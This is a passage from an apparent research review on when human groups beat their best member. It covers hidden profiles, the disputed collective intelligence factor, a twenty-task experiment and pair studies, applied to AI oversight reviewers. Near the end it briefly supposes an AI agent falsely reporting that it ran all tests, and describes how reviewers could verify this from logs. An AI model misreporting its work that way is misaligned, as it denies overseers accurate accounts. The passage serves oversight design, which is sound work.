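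Part of the gain may also come from the scoring. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were more likely to agree unanimously on any candidate. Some groups without a facilitator may have had a majority for the best candidate but failed to persuade the third member, so a panel that decides by majority might gain less from a facilitator.

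Most of these groups consisted of strangers who met once. Members of an oversight team often know each other, which may be an advantage. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups had to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the evidence, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when individual members held critical clues. The researchers attribute this to strangers combining their opinions while acquaintances pooled their information.

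### How common are hidden profiles?

Psychologists build these tasks to mislead every member, and critics can fairly ask how often that happens outside a laboratory. A profile is hidden only when the division of facts consistently makes a worse option look better. Members can hold different facts without being misled. In an example from Stasser and Titus, seven facts favour option A and four favour option B. If three people share one fact on each side and divide the rest evenly, each may know three facts for A and two for B. They would all prefer A before they met, and a quick vote would give the right answer.

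Schulz-Hardt and colleagues answer that these are the situations in which a meeting could be worth the time and money. Discussion takes more of both than asking one person or polling several, and it doesn't improve the decision if the members' first preferences are already right. It is worthwhile only if most members start out wrong and can correct each other by exchanging information. Hidden profiles are the standard example.

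The reply explains why hidden profiles matter when they occur, but it does not show that they are common. It also leaves out other ways discussion can help. For example, the groups that cracked letter codes beat their best individuals by reasoning better together, without any hidden facts.

In AI oversight, a laboratory creates the conditions for a hidden profile when it sends every reviewer the same favourable test summary while each specialist keeps their own worrying observations. Dividing raw test results among reviewers at random probably doesn't create those conditions, because each reviewer will tend to see a fair sample. Pooling is unnecessary when one fact is reason enough to stop a release and any reviewer can block it. If the customer's plan to remove the filter is such a fact, Erin can object on that ground alone. The danger is greatest when several moderate warnings add up to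 a serious one and nobody has seen more than one of them.

### A best member who can't be right

The usual comparison with the best member can mislead here because every member may start out wrong. Suppose Carla, Dev and Erin all wrongly prefer to release the model. If their panel decides to release it, the panel has failed but still equalled its best member. It beats its best member by deciding correctly, even if most panels like it fail.

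The pilot experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare a group with its best member. In the groups whose members disagreed but all favored a wrong pilot beforehand, the 26% that found the right pilot beat their best member. In the groups where one member favored the right pilot, the 38% that chose someone else did worse than that member. The comparison therefore shows a gain for the groups that succeeded 26% of the time and a loss for those that succeeded 62% of the time, even though a laboratory would prefer the second result.

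*Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential by its members' average performance before the discussion. By that standard, Stasser and Titus's groups with scattered facts gained nothing: about 23% of their members chose the best candidate alone, and 18% of the groups did so after discussion. In the professor task, one member in three had facts that favoured the right candidate, so the 33% success rate without a facilitator is roughly what the groups could have expected from letting a randomly chosen member decide.

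A manager can also give one person all the facts. In the 1985 experiment, 67% of individuals with full information preferred the best candidate, compared with 18% of groups whose facts were split among members. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their materials, 62 of 71 people (87%) who read everything chose the best pilot, compared with 35% of groups with split facts. One well-informed reviewer may be better than a panel whose members have each read part of the file. Groups whose members had all read everything did better still, with success rates of 83% and 100% in the two experiments.

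It matters when people see all the facts, too. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants also ended up with all of them, but only after forming a preference from a misleading selection. A laboratory that wants three reviewers to judge a release should therefore send each of them the whole file before they form a view. This takes three times as much reading as dividing the file, and the file won't include a warning that Erin has heard but nobody has written down.

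## The collective intelligence factor and the failures to replicate it

Some researchers think that teams differ in a general ability that they carry from task to task, even though the same team can do well on one task and badly on the next. Similarly, a person who is quick at algebra is often quick at word puzzles. If a short test could measure that ability in teams, a laboratory could test its teams of overseers once and give the hardest work to the highest scorers.

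*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reported such an ability and called it collective intelligence, or the c factor. Researchers have argued ever since about whether it exists and, if so, whether it is anything more than the intelligence of a team's members.

### How a factor comes out of a table of scores

The idea of a collective intelligence factor comes from intelligence testing. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence, g, which they infer from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means they are unrelated.

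Woolley and colleagues applied the same method to groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual pattern puzzles called matrices, agreed on moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text into a shared document. The groups' scores correlated as follows:

| | Brainstorming | Matrices | Moral judgement | Shopping trip |
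|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | .30 | | | |
| Moral judgement | .12 | .27 | | |
| Shopping trip | .21 | .38 | .18 | |
| Typing | .13 | .50 | .25 | .43 |

All ten correlations are positive, and they average .28. A factor analysis estimates one underlying score per group that best accounts for this pattern. In the simplest version, that score is a weighted sum of the group's task scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between groups as possible. Matrices and typing get the largest weights here because they correlate most strongly with the other tasks. This first factor accounted for 43% of the variance (the total spread in the scores), and the next for 18%.

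The first factor always explains a sizeable share of the variance when there are only a few tasks, so the 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Five tasks with correlations of .28 give 42%, close to the actual result, but five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, and three would give 33%. Chance correlations in small samples push the figure up further. Woolley and colleagues checked for this using a threshold of about 28%, which only the first factor exceeded.

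The 43% also includes luck and skills specific to one task. When Woolley and colleagues counted only what the tasks had in common, the share fell to 31%, and it varied by task. Slides from a talk by Woolley, posted by Northwestern University (2013), give each task's "loading", its correlation with the factor, which ranges from .32 to .72. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor explains about 10% of the variance in the task with the weakest loading and 52% in the task with the strongest. The two weakest loadings, .32 and .36, fit brainstorming and moral judgement in the table. Even in the original study, a group's general ability only weakly predicted how well it brainstormed.

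### What the 2010 studies found

At the end of each session, the groups played checkers against a computer, which tested whether c predicted performance on a new task. The groups' c scores correlated .52 with their checkers results, compared with .18 for their members' average intelligence and .13 for the highest member's intelligence. However, the typing task alone correlated .44 with the checkers results, so one short task predicted them nearly as well as c did.

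The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor explained 44% of the variance. The final task was an architectural design problem. When 63 people did this task alone, their intelligence predicted their scores (r = .33). In groups, the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict the result (r = .18). The c score predicted the result, but less well than it had predicted checkers.

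Across both studies, c had weak but statistically significant correlations with the members' average intelligence (.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (.19). In the first study alone, the correlations were .19 and .27, but neither was significant, because the threshold for significance with 40 groups is about .31. The data therefore don't support the stronger claim that the intelligence of a group's members is irrelevant.

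Three other things predicted c. The first was social perceptiveness, which Woolley and colleagues measured with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test where people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of the eyes. A group's average score correlated .26 with c. The second was equal turn-taking. In groups that wore badges to record speech, c was lower where a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −.41 with the variance in speaking turns). The third was the share of women, which correlated .23 with c, apparently in large part because the women scored higher on social perceptiveness. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

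The researchers did not assign groups to speak more or less equally, so their results don't show that making everyone speak equally would improve a team. Equal discussion may help groups solve problems, or people may join in more when the work is going well.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no c factor in groups that worked online. They had 86 groups of three to five people do four tasks over Gmail chat. According to their summary in LSE Business Review, *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017), the tasks were brainstorming, choosing between options, negotiating, and a complex problem that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −.05, so a group that did well on one was no more likely to do well on another.

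This study also shows why the share of variance is a poor test on its own. A review of research on the c factor, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), lists a first factor that explains 42% of the variance for Barlow and Dennis's groups, almost the same as in the 2010 studies. That figure comes from only three tasks, and the first factor would explain 33% even if the tasks were unrelated.

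Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, reported a c factor in groups that communicated only by text. The eyes test predicted c about as well in these groups as in face-to-face groups, even though the members never saw each other. Barlow and Dennis later suggested that the c factor reflects an ability to work well face to face, which doesn't help in a text chat. Given the 2014 result, the use of text chat can't fully explain their failure to replicate the c factor.

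The choice of tasks may partly explain why Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups. Rowe, Hattie and Hester point out that there is little evidence that these tasks measure ability reliably, and scores that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. However, Barlow and Dennis had also given the tasks to 91 people working alone, and found a general factor that correlated .32 with a standard intelligence test. The tasks therefore measured something general in individuals, though not in groups.

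Bates and Gupta (2017) concluded almost the opposite, that groups are intelligent simply because their members are. They tested 312 people in three studies, with 26 groups in the first and 40 in each of the others. They found a single factor, but members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. When they combined the last two studies in a model that allows for measurement error, IQ explained essentially all of the general factor. Neither turn-taking nor the share of women had the predicted effect.

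If IQ explains 80% of the variance in group scores, as Bates and Gupta found, its correlation with those scores is about .9. Woolley and colleagues' 2010 paper reported a correlation of .15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A more plausible reason is that Bates and Gupta's group tasks were much more like ordinary intelligence tests.

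*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) provides some evidence for this explanation. The study tested 85 students in 29 groups. Members' average IQ correlated .69 with the group's score on matrices, a task found in many intelligence tests, but only .24 with the group's total score on all five tasks, which included brainstorming and remembering details from a film.

They also found that two factors described the results better than one. The first covered solving new problems and the second vocabulary, which matches a long-standing distinction in research on individuals between "fluid" and "crystallised" intelligence. But the two-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards, and it rests on only five tasks and 29 groups.

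None of the three predictors from 2010 was statistically significant in this study. The small sample is enough to explain the result for social perceptiveness. Its correlation with group scores was .27, almost identical to the original .26, but with 29 groups a correlation must exceed about .37 to be significant. The other two results are harder to dismiss because they were in the opposite direction from the 2010 findings. Groups with less equal turn-taking and groups with fewer women did slightly better.

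A larger study, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), tested 105 pairs of Australian students. The researchers extracted a single factor from three tasks with clear right answers, after dropping a geography quiz that did not fit. The pairs' scores on this factor correlated .65 with their members' average intelligence. This correlation is high partly because one of the three tasks was a second version of the puzzle test that measured the members' own intelligence. Social perceptiveness also predicted higher scores, even though the researchers used a different test of it, but equal turn-taking did not. The share of women had no reliable effect overall.

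Social perceptiveness has held up best of the claimed predictors, while equal turn-taking has replicated poorly outside the original team's work. This research gives a laboratory little reason to enforce equal speaking time. In Blanchard and colleagues' study, the pairs that gained most from working together took turns less equally than the weakest pairs. The researchers suggest that the more knowledgeable person may have taken the lead.

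### Disputes over method

The disagreements so far are mainly about data. Different groups did different tasks and got different scores. Other disputes are about how to interpret scores that both sides accept.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples totalling 487 groups. They argue that the general factor explains very little of the variance in many tasks, such as brainstorming in the 2010 data. They also describe two ways the correlations could arise without a general group ability.

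One possible explanation is a lack of effort, since a few groups that don't try would be enough to create an apparent c factor. Suppose 36 of 40 groups try hard, and their scores on different tasks are unrelated. The other four give up and score two standard deviations lower on every task. Across all 40 groups, any two tasks will then correlate at about .26, nearly as high as the average correlation in the 2010 study.

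Scores on different tasks can also correlate because the same people do every task. A group with three strong members, for example, will tend to score well on everything. A researcher who wants to show that the group itself has an ability first has to remove the effect of its members' abilities. Crede and Howardson used simulations to argue that little would be left.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data support neither explanation. They agreed that researchers need better measures. According to Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, Woolley and her colleagues also pointed out that the simulations' assumptions did not match most of the tasks the groups had done.

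Rowe, Hattie and Hester are also sceptical of the c factor, but they think Crede and Howardson go too far. Individual intelligence tests often contain pairs of tasks with low or even negative correlations, and psychologists do not abandon g because of them. In one sample of 85 people, g explained an average of 30% of the variance in four subtests, the same as the average for c across the group studies Rowe and colleagues examined. Rejecting c because it explains too little would therefore mean rejecting many measurements of g as well.

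How to control for members' intelligence is harder to settle. In most studies, individuals take one test and groups do a different set of tasks, and researchers then check whether the members' average score predicts the group's. If it predicts poorly, the group may have an ability of its own, or the test and the tasks may measure different things. Averages also hide differences between groups. Three people with IQs of 114, 115 and 116 have the same average as three with 100, 115 and 130, but only the second group has a member who stands out. Rowe, Hattie and Munro recommend giving individuals and groups equivalent versions of the same validated tests.

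### The case from 1,356 groups

The defenders' best answer to the small failed replications is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro's summary, the average correlation between tasks was .27 and the factor explained 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. The scores also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. This pattern is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

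Riedl and colleagues found that how a group worked together was the best predictor of c, ahead of its members' skill and the group's make-up. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a chapter published by the OECD, explains that groups do better when their members put in more effort, choose a good strategy, and give each part of the work to whoever is best at it. A team needs to do the last of these to benefit from its best member. But the researchers calculate these measures from records of the members' activity on the test itself. A group whose members work hard during the test will tend to score higher on it, so part of the relationship is to be expected.

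The main weakness of the large data set is that all 22 studies come from the same research team, and only about half had been published. That would matter less if other teams had obtained the same result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found 19 samples in the literature. All 12 by Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the c factor, while all seven by other researchers failed to, at least in part. Those seven include three from Bates and Gupta, who did find a general factor and disagreed only about its source.

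This split does not show which side is right. The original team mostly used its own set of tasks, so its studies may agree because they share the same test. The independent researchers changed the tasks, the setting or both, so none repeated the original study exactly. Sample size was also a problem. Detecting a correlation of .30 reliably takes about 84 groups, and roughly 80% of the samples were too small to detect the relationships the review was looking for. The most useful next study would have an independent team give the original tasks to a few hundred groups.

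Rowe, Hattie and Hester also combined the results on whether c predicts how groups do on a separate task. The correlation was .26 across 857 groups, with a 95% confidence interval from .10 to .40, compared with .06 across 366 groups for members' average IQ. However, all but one of the samples behind the .26 came from Woolley and her collaborators, and three earlier meta-analyses of group performance outside the c-factor studies had found an average correlation of .28 for members' IQ.

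In the original team's newest analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) make a partial concession about structure. They argue that collective intelligence emerges from three narrower abilities: collective memory, attention and reasoning. They describe their model as hierarchical, with a general factor above the three abilities. It fitted better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups.

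This new interpretation probably rests on the same evidence as in 2021, since the numbers of studies, people and groups are the same. Also, when a model has exactly three narrower factors, adding a general factor above them normally fits the data exactly as well as letting the three correlate freely. A good fit can therefore support the three abilities, but it can't show that a general ability lies behind them.

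### Tasks with and without a right answer

A review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues may explain some of the conflict. According to descriptions by Rowe, Hattie and Munro and by Blanchard and colleagues, the review found the c factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems, which have a clear route to a correct answer. For ill-structured tasks, such as those involving creativity, planning or conflicting interests, performance split into several separate abilities.

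This explanation fits some of the evidence well. Brainstorming and moral judgement, neither of which has a single right answer, had the weakest loadings in the 2010 study. Barlow and Dennis used brainstorming, choice and negotiation, and found no factor. Bates and Gupta used problems closer to intelligence tests, as did Blanchard and colleagues, and both found a factor closely tied to members' intelligence. The explanation fits the shopping trip less well, since that task involved planning and negotiation but still correlated .38 with matrices and .43 with typing.

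If the review is right, a c score would be most useful for overseers who check answers against a clear standard, such as whether code passes its tests. It would be less useful for a team of auditors, because investigating a model has no set procedure and often no agreed answer. But on well-structured tasks, members' individual intelligence also seems to predict group performance well, so a laboratory may learn little from a c score that it couldn't learn by testing its overseers separately.

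### A ranking of teams

Even if the correlation of .26 is accurate, c predicts a team's performance on a new task only roughly. If a laboratory picked two teams at random and gave the task to the one with the higher c score, it would choose the better team about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that c scores and task scores both follow a bell curve. At the ends of the confidence interval, the 58% would become 53% or 63%.

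Some people have hoped to use this research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One online proposal relied on the 2010 correlations to suggest that groups could be made better at thinking together. A commenter objected that the work had failed to replicate, citing Bates and Gupta. Their study is a good reason for caution about the claims on turn-taking and the share of women, but a weaker objection to a general factor, since they found one too.

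The dispute over the c factor matters less than it might seem for whether teams outperform their best member, because the c factor only compares teams with other teams. Suppose three teams score 60, 70 and 80 on one task and 62, 72 and 82 on another. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find one general factor that explains all the variance. Each team's best member, working alone, might have scored five points more than the team on both tasks, in which case every team fell short of its best member, or five points less, in which case every team showed strong synergy. The c factor is the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the members' own scores.

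Teams could also beat their best members on every task while their rankings changed completely from one task to the next. Barlow and Dennis's failure to find a c factor is therefore not evidence that their groups did worse than their best members. To test whether groups outperform their best members, researchers have to give individuals and groups the same tasks and compare their scores, as *The Task Space* did with twenty tasks.

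The two questions are easy to confuse because, as Janssens and colleagues note, researchers often use "collective intelligence" and "team synergy" to mean the same thing. The weak correlation between c and the cleverest member's intelligence adds to the confusion, since it could equally mean that groups outperform their best member or that they waste that person's ability. If teams always followed their cleverest member, and that member was also the best at the task, the correlation would be high.

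Blanchard and colleagues did compare groups with individuals. On matched halves of the matrix test, pairs solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for people working alone. But the 69% is an average across both members of each pair, so the result shows only weak synergy, and the better member may have done at least as well as the pair.

One study in Rowe, Hattie and Hester's review comes closer to linking the two questions. Woolley and Aggarwal measured both c and "team synergy" in 59 groups and found a correlation of .29. Teams with higher c scores apparently tended to gain more from working together, but a team can gain more than other teams and still do worse than its best member.

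## Twenty tasks in one experiment: how often groups beat the best individual

Studies of single tasks have reached conflicting conclusions about teams. Husband studied puzzle-solving in 1940 and concluded that groups are better at work that needs originality and insight but not at routine work. Later researchers found that groups beat the best individuals at solving letter codes but did worse at brainstorming than people working separately.

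In *The Task Space*, published in March 2026, Xinlan Emily Hu, Mark Whiting, Linnea Gandhi, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq gave groups and individuals twenty different tasks under the same conditions. The 2010 work that introduced the c factor used about half as many tasks and never varied their difficulty.

### Alone, in threes or in sixes

The researchers chose the tasks from a collection of 102 used in earlier experiments on groups. The tasks included making words from letters, solving anagrams, writing advertisements, typing, discussing moral dilemmas and playing the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions.

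The 1,231 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers randomly assigned 193 of them to work alone and the rest to 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each individual or group did five tasks, each with a practice round followed by three scored versions. This produced 5,972 scores, or about 33 for each combination of task, difficulty and group size.

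The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people drawn at random from those who had done the same version of the task alone. They divided the group's score by the highest score in that set or, for a weaker comparison, by the score of a random member. In both cases, a ratio of 1 is a tie. Suppose a group of three makes 24 words, and three people working separately make 20, 15 and 10. The group scores 1.2 against the best of them, and 1.6 if the random member is the one who made 15.

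Groups and individuals were both new to the task, which avoids one weakness of the classroom studies, where teams saw every question for the second time. But the best individual is again picked after the scores are known, and the score a group has to beat rises with group size. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six 1.27. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a group of three has to beat about 58.5 and a group of six about 62.7.

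### Five tasks out of twenty

Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the 120 conditions (combinations of task, difficulty and group size). They beat the best individual in only five tasks and 26% of conditions. Compared with the best individual, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better.

The 26% depends on the mix of tasks, so it is not a general success rate for teams. The researchers picked some tasks by hand and sampled others at random from their collection, which they do not present as representative of group work. With more word puzzles and fewer arcade games, the figure would probably have been higher. The contrast between 93% and 26% is more informative because both figures come from the same groups doing the same tasks.

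Standard task categories were little help in predicting where groups would beat the best individual. The psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme, which sorts group tasks into eight types, classes both making words and writing advertisements as generating ideas. Groups beat the best individual at making words but not at writing advertisements. Among judgement tasks, they failed to beat the best individual at recalling lists of words or judging moving dots, but their gain on a task called Recall Association was the second largest of all twenty.

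How the tasks are scored may explain part of the spread. Listing words has no maximum score, and six people can write down more words than one person can. On a task with a maximum score, a group can't beat an individual who reaches 90% of the maximum by more than about 11%. So a gain of 60% is possible only on some tasks, and it may partly reflect having more people to do the work.

### Predicting the result from 24 features

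The researchers wanted to predict how groups would do on tasks they had not yet tried. They took 24 features from five older classification schemes and turned each into a question, such as whether it is efficient for members to work on separate parts of the task, or whether people would accept the right answer once somebody had explained it.

A panel of 121 trained crowd workers answered 23 of these questions for the 102 tasks, and the researchers answered the last one themselves. On average, about 23 people rated each task. On a yes-or-no question, the task's score is the share of raters who said yes, so a task that 90% of raters called divisible scores 0.9 on divisibility.

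The researchers then fitted a statistical model relating the features to the results of 15 tasks and used it to predict the results of the other five. The model also included group size, difficulty and pairs of features in combination. The 24 features form 276 pairs, far too many to estimate from 15 tasks, so the researchers used an elastic net, a method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features or drops them altogether.

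The table shows the model's typical error on the five new tasks, in the same units as the ratios. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| What the model knew about the task | Error against best individual | Error against random individual |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Only the features from McGrath's scheme | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Only McGrath's task type | 0.37 | 0.77 |

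The version given only the task type did no better than always guessing the average of the first 15 tasks. The version given the full set of features did clearly better. According to MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), the nature of the task accounts for around 40–43% of the variance in the outcome.

That sounds more precise than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. Cutting the typical error from 0.37 to 0.28 reduces the squared error by about 43%, but the error itself by only a quarter. If the model predicts that a team will score 1.1, or 10% better than the best individual, the true figure could easily be 0.82 or 1.38. A manager could use the model to rule out clearly unsuitable tasks, but often couldn't use it to tell whether a particular team would beat its best member.

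Five tasks are also a small test. The researchers checked whether the differences between models could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling the data points from those five tasks, but this doesn't show how much the errors would change with five other tasks. The gap between 0.28 and 0.31 could plausibly disappear, although the gap between 0.28 and 0.37 seems more likely to remain.

To see which features mattered most, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was whether a task has a correct answer that people can demonstrate to each other. It accounted for about 20% of the model's error in the comparison with the best individual and about 15% in the comparison with a random individual. Creative work came next, at just over 10% in both comparisons.

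Two other features contributed close to 5% each. Groups did better when they could divide the work into separate parts, and worse when people could not be sure whether a solution would work. Whether a task was all-or-nothing made almost no difference.

### Words, slogans and moral dilemmas

Creative work favours groups even though they do badly at brainstorming, partly because the baseline was lower. These groups did not have to beat the pooled ideas of separate individuals. Creative tasks also differ in how easily people can check the results.

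Making words and writing advertisements are about equally creative. When people make words from letters, anyone can tell whether a word is real, so members can work separately and combine the words they find. A group writing an advertisement has to choose the most appealing version, but nobody can check the choice during the meeting, and even afterwards it is hard to predict which headlines people will click on. Open-ended tasks like this probably explain why MIT Sloan reports that individuals tended to do better on more creative work, even though creativity favours groups in the model.

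Anagrams and moral dilemmas show the same contrast without the creative element. Anagrams, where discussion ends once somebody notices that OBTTLE spells "bottle", were among the tasks where groups gained most, while moral reasoning, where people can disagree indefinitely about the right answer, was among those where they gained least.

Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they pool different perspectives, but that pooling them is very inefficient and can lead to conflict. This is plausible, but the 24 features can't be used to test it because they describe the work, not how people behaved while doing it.

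The researchers also did not vary one feature of the tasks at a time. Making words, for example, is easy to check, easy to divide and scored by counting, and twenty tasks are too few to fully separate the effects of these features. *The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) came closer to isolating the effect of how easily people can check an answer. It used two puzzles that were about equally hard to solve, with between 17% and 19% of participants solving the hard version of each.

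In the first puzzle, participants had to find a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. They could check a proposed route just by tracing it. The second puzzle was a game in which two players take turns moving through a network without revisiting a point, and the first to reach a dead end loses. Participants had to choose a move that guaranteed a win. To check someone else's choice, they had to think through every reply the opponent could make.

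Everyone first tried a puzzle alone and then judged a correct solution, a wrong one and their own. Of those who had failed to solve it, 88% accepted the correct route, but only 36% accepted the correct move in the game. When the solution was wrong, 94% rejected the route and 45% rejected the move.

Assuming that everyone who solved a puzzle also recognised the correct solution, about 90% of participants would accept the right route and 47% the right move. Adding members therefore makes a correct majority more likely for the route but slightly less likely for the game, although a larger group is also more likely to include someone who can solve the game. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, performance on the game peaked at 12 members and declined in larger groups.

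The participants never talked to each other, and they saw solutions without any explanation. A real team would probably do better if the person who had solved the game could explain the solution to the others. But the experiment shows that groups can do much better on one problem than on another that is equally hard for individuals.

### Do harder tasks favour teams?

Most people would probably save a team for the hardest problems. The best evidence for doing so comes from the room-assignment study by Almaatouq, Watts and colleagues. Almaatouq and Watts also worked on the twenty-task experiment.

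The room problems are useful because researchers can make them harder without changing anything else. A simple problem has six students, four rooms and two rules about who may live where. A complex one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the problems by how much work a computer program needed to solve them.

In the first phase, 1,200 people each solved five problems alone. In the second phase, 828 of them took part, 591 in groups of three and 237 alone. The researchers compared each group with three people who had worked alone. They defined the "best" of the three as the one who had done best in the first phase, since a manager could choose someone the same way before assigning the work.

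The groups' gains in speed and efficiency on complex problems did not extend to quality. Across all difficulties, groups scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on quality than a random individual. They scored about 0.08 lower than the individual with the best record, even though luck in the second phase played no part in choosing that individual. This second difference was only just statistically significant.

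The software recorded the time of every move, so the researchers could see where groups gained and lost time. Whatever the difficulty, groups spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution, and then took longer to agree to submit. This added a fairly fixed amount of time, while the benefit of working together grew with the difficulty of the problem. The main benefit was that groups found their best solution faster, but only on complex problems.

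Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution automatically and letting one member decide when the work is finished. These changes might narrow the gap in quality, but they would not be enough for strong synergy, because the best solutions the groups found, submitted or not, were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals.

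*The Task Space* reports that in the 2026 experiment, groups of three again did better as the room problems became more complex, at least relative to a random individual. In Whac-a-Mole, groups did worse relative to both random and best individuals as the game got harder. The researchers do not explain why, but a harder game may leave players less time to coordinate. If so, difficulty may help teams when it adds parts that members can work on, but hurt them when it mainly adds time pressure.

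The pattern may not be stable even for the room problems. Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, adapted these problems for 85 people, mostly students in the Netherlands, who worked online either alone or in groups of three. Group members could see and talk to each other instead of typing in a chat. Working together improved scores on the simple problems but lowered them on the complex ones.

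This study is much smaller, with only 14 groups made up of 42 people, and it had far fewer participants than the 152 the researchers had planned for. Its complex problems, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, were also far easier than the hardest ones in the 2021 study. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is another reason not to give a task to a team just because it is hard.

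### Strangers, short tasks and a borrowed best member

No one in the 2026 experiment did the same task both alone and in a group, so the "best individual" was always someone from outside the group, drawn from a pool of similar people. Because people were randomly assigned to work alone or in a group, the comparison is fair on average. But a particular group's best member may have been much stronger or weaker than the best individual it was compared with.

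The experiment therefore can't show what share of groups beat their own best member. It also can't show whether groups followed or ignored that member's advice. The 26% is a share of conditions, each based on an average over several groups.

The groups were made up of online workers who probably didn't know each other. If Michaelsen is right that people in new groups avoid disagreement, established teams should do better than these did. Hu and her colleagues also point out that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and possible to do with minimal training, which is true of few jobs in an organisation.

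Specialised work could change the results in either direction. A security expert may outperform colleagues by a wider margin than the best of three strangers outperforms the other two at anagrams, which would make the expert harder for a team to beat. But specialists also know different things, which gives a team more knowledge to combine. The researchers expect that a similar map of workplace tasks would need new features that describe skills and roles.

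### Where three oversight tasks would fall

The researchers published the questions they gave their panel, so a laboratory could use them to rate its own oversight work. Because the panel rated only laboratory tasks from research on groups, the placements below are inferences from the questions.

| Task | Can others verify the right answer? | Can members divide the work? | Uncertainty about whether an answer is right | Likely result for a team |
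|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking code against tests | Yes | Yes | Low | Good chance of beating the best reviewer |
| Rating how helpful a reply is | Mostly not | Not for a single reply | High | Better than an average reviewer, probably not the best |
| Judging whether a model is deceptive | Rarely | Evidence yes, verdict no | High | Better than an average reviewer, probably not the best |

Checking code against tests is closest to the anagrams, because a failing test is easy to demonstrate. Members can also divide the files among themselves. If they do this and never speak, they are a nominal group, and the laboratory doesn't need to hold a meeting. Discussion is more likely to help with faults that involve several files, when different reviewers have each seen part of the problem.

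Rating a reply's helpfulness is more like writing an advertisement. Reviewers could disagree about whether a long, cautious answer is more helpful than a short, direct one, and nothing in the reply would settle it. They can easily divide a batch of 500 replies, but then only one person judges each reply. The laboratory also has to choose a standard, such as how satisfied users were later, before it can identify the best reviewer, and a different standard could make a different reviewer the best.

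Judging whether a model is deceptive is the hardest task to place. There may be a fact about whether the model is misleading its users, so a rater could reasonably say the task has an objectively correct solution, yet might doubt that colleagues would recognise it. When the researchers ranked the features, they merged seven questions about correct and verifiable answers into one because the responses were closely related across their tasks. For deception, the responses would probably diverge, so a prediction based on the merged feature would be especially doubtful.

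The task also partly resembles the game that Amir and colleagues used. To check a colleague's verdict, a reviewer has to work out how the model would behave in situations nobody has tried. A team could improve its chances by starting with a narrower question that it can check. For instance, if an AI agent reports that it ran all the tests, one member can search the activity log for the test run and show the others whether it took place. The members would then agree on whether the report was false, though they still wouldn't know whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

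## Pairs of unequal ability: when discussion helps or harms the better judge

Unlike the twenty-task experiment, experiments on pairs can compare a team with its own best member. Two people first answer alone, which shows how good each is, and then answer together. Whether the pair beats its better member depends largely on how much the two differ in ability.

### Looking for a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch. The two then shared their answers and, if they disagreed, talked until they settled on one. Afterwards they learned which answer was correct.

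The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's answers and of each pair's joint answers, which is how sharply the answers improve as the target becomes easier to see. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs, the weaker partner always had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger one. The pairs were clearly more sensitive than their better members, which is strong synergy.

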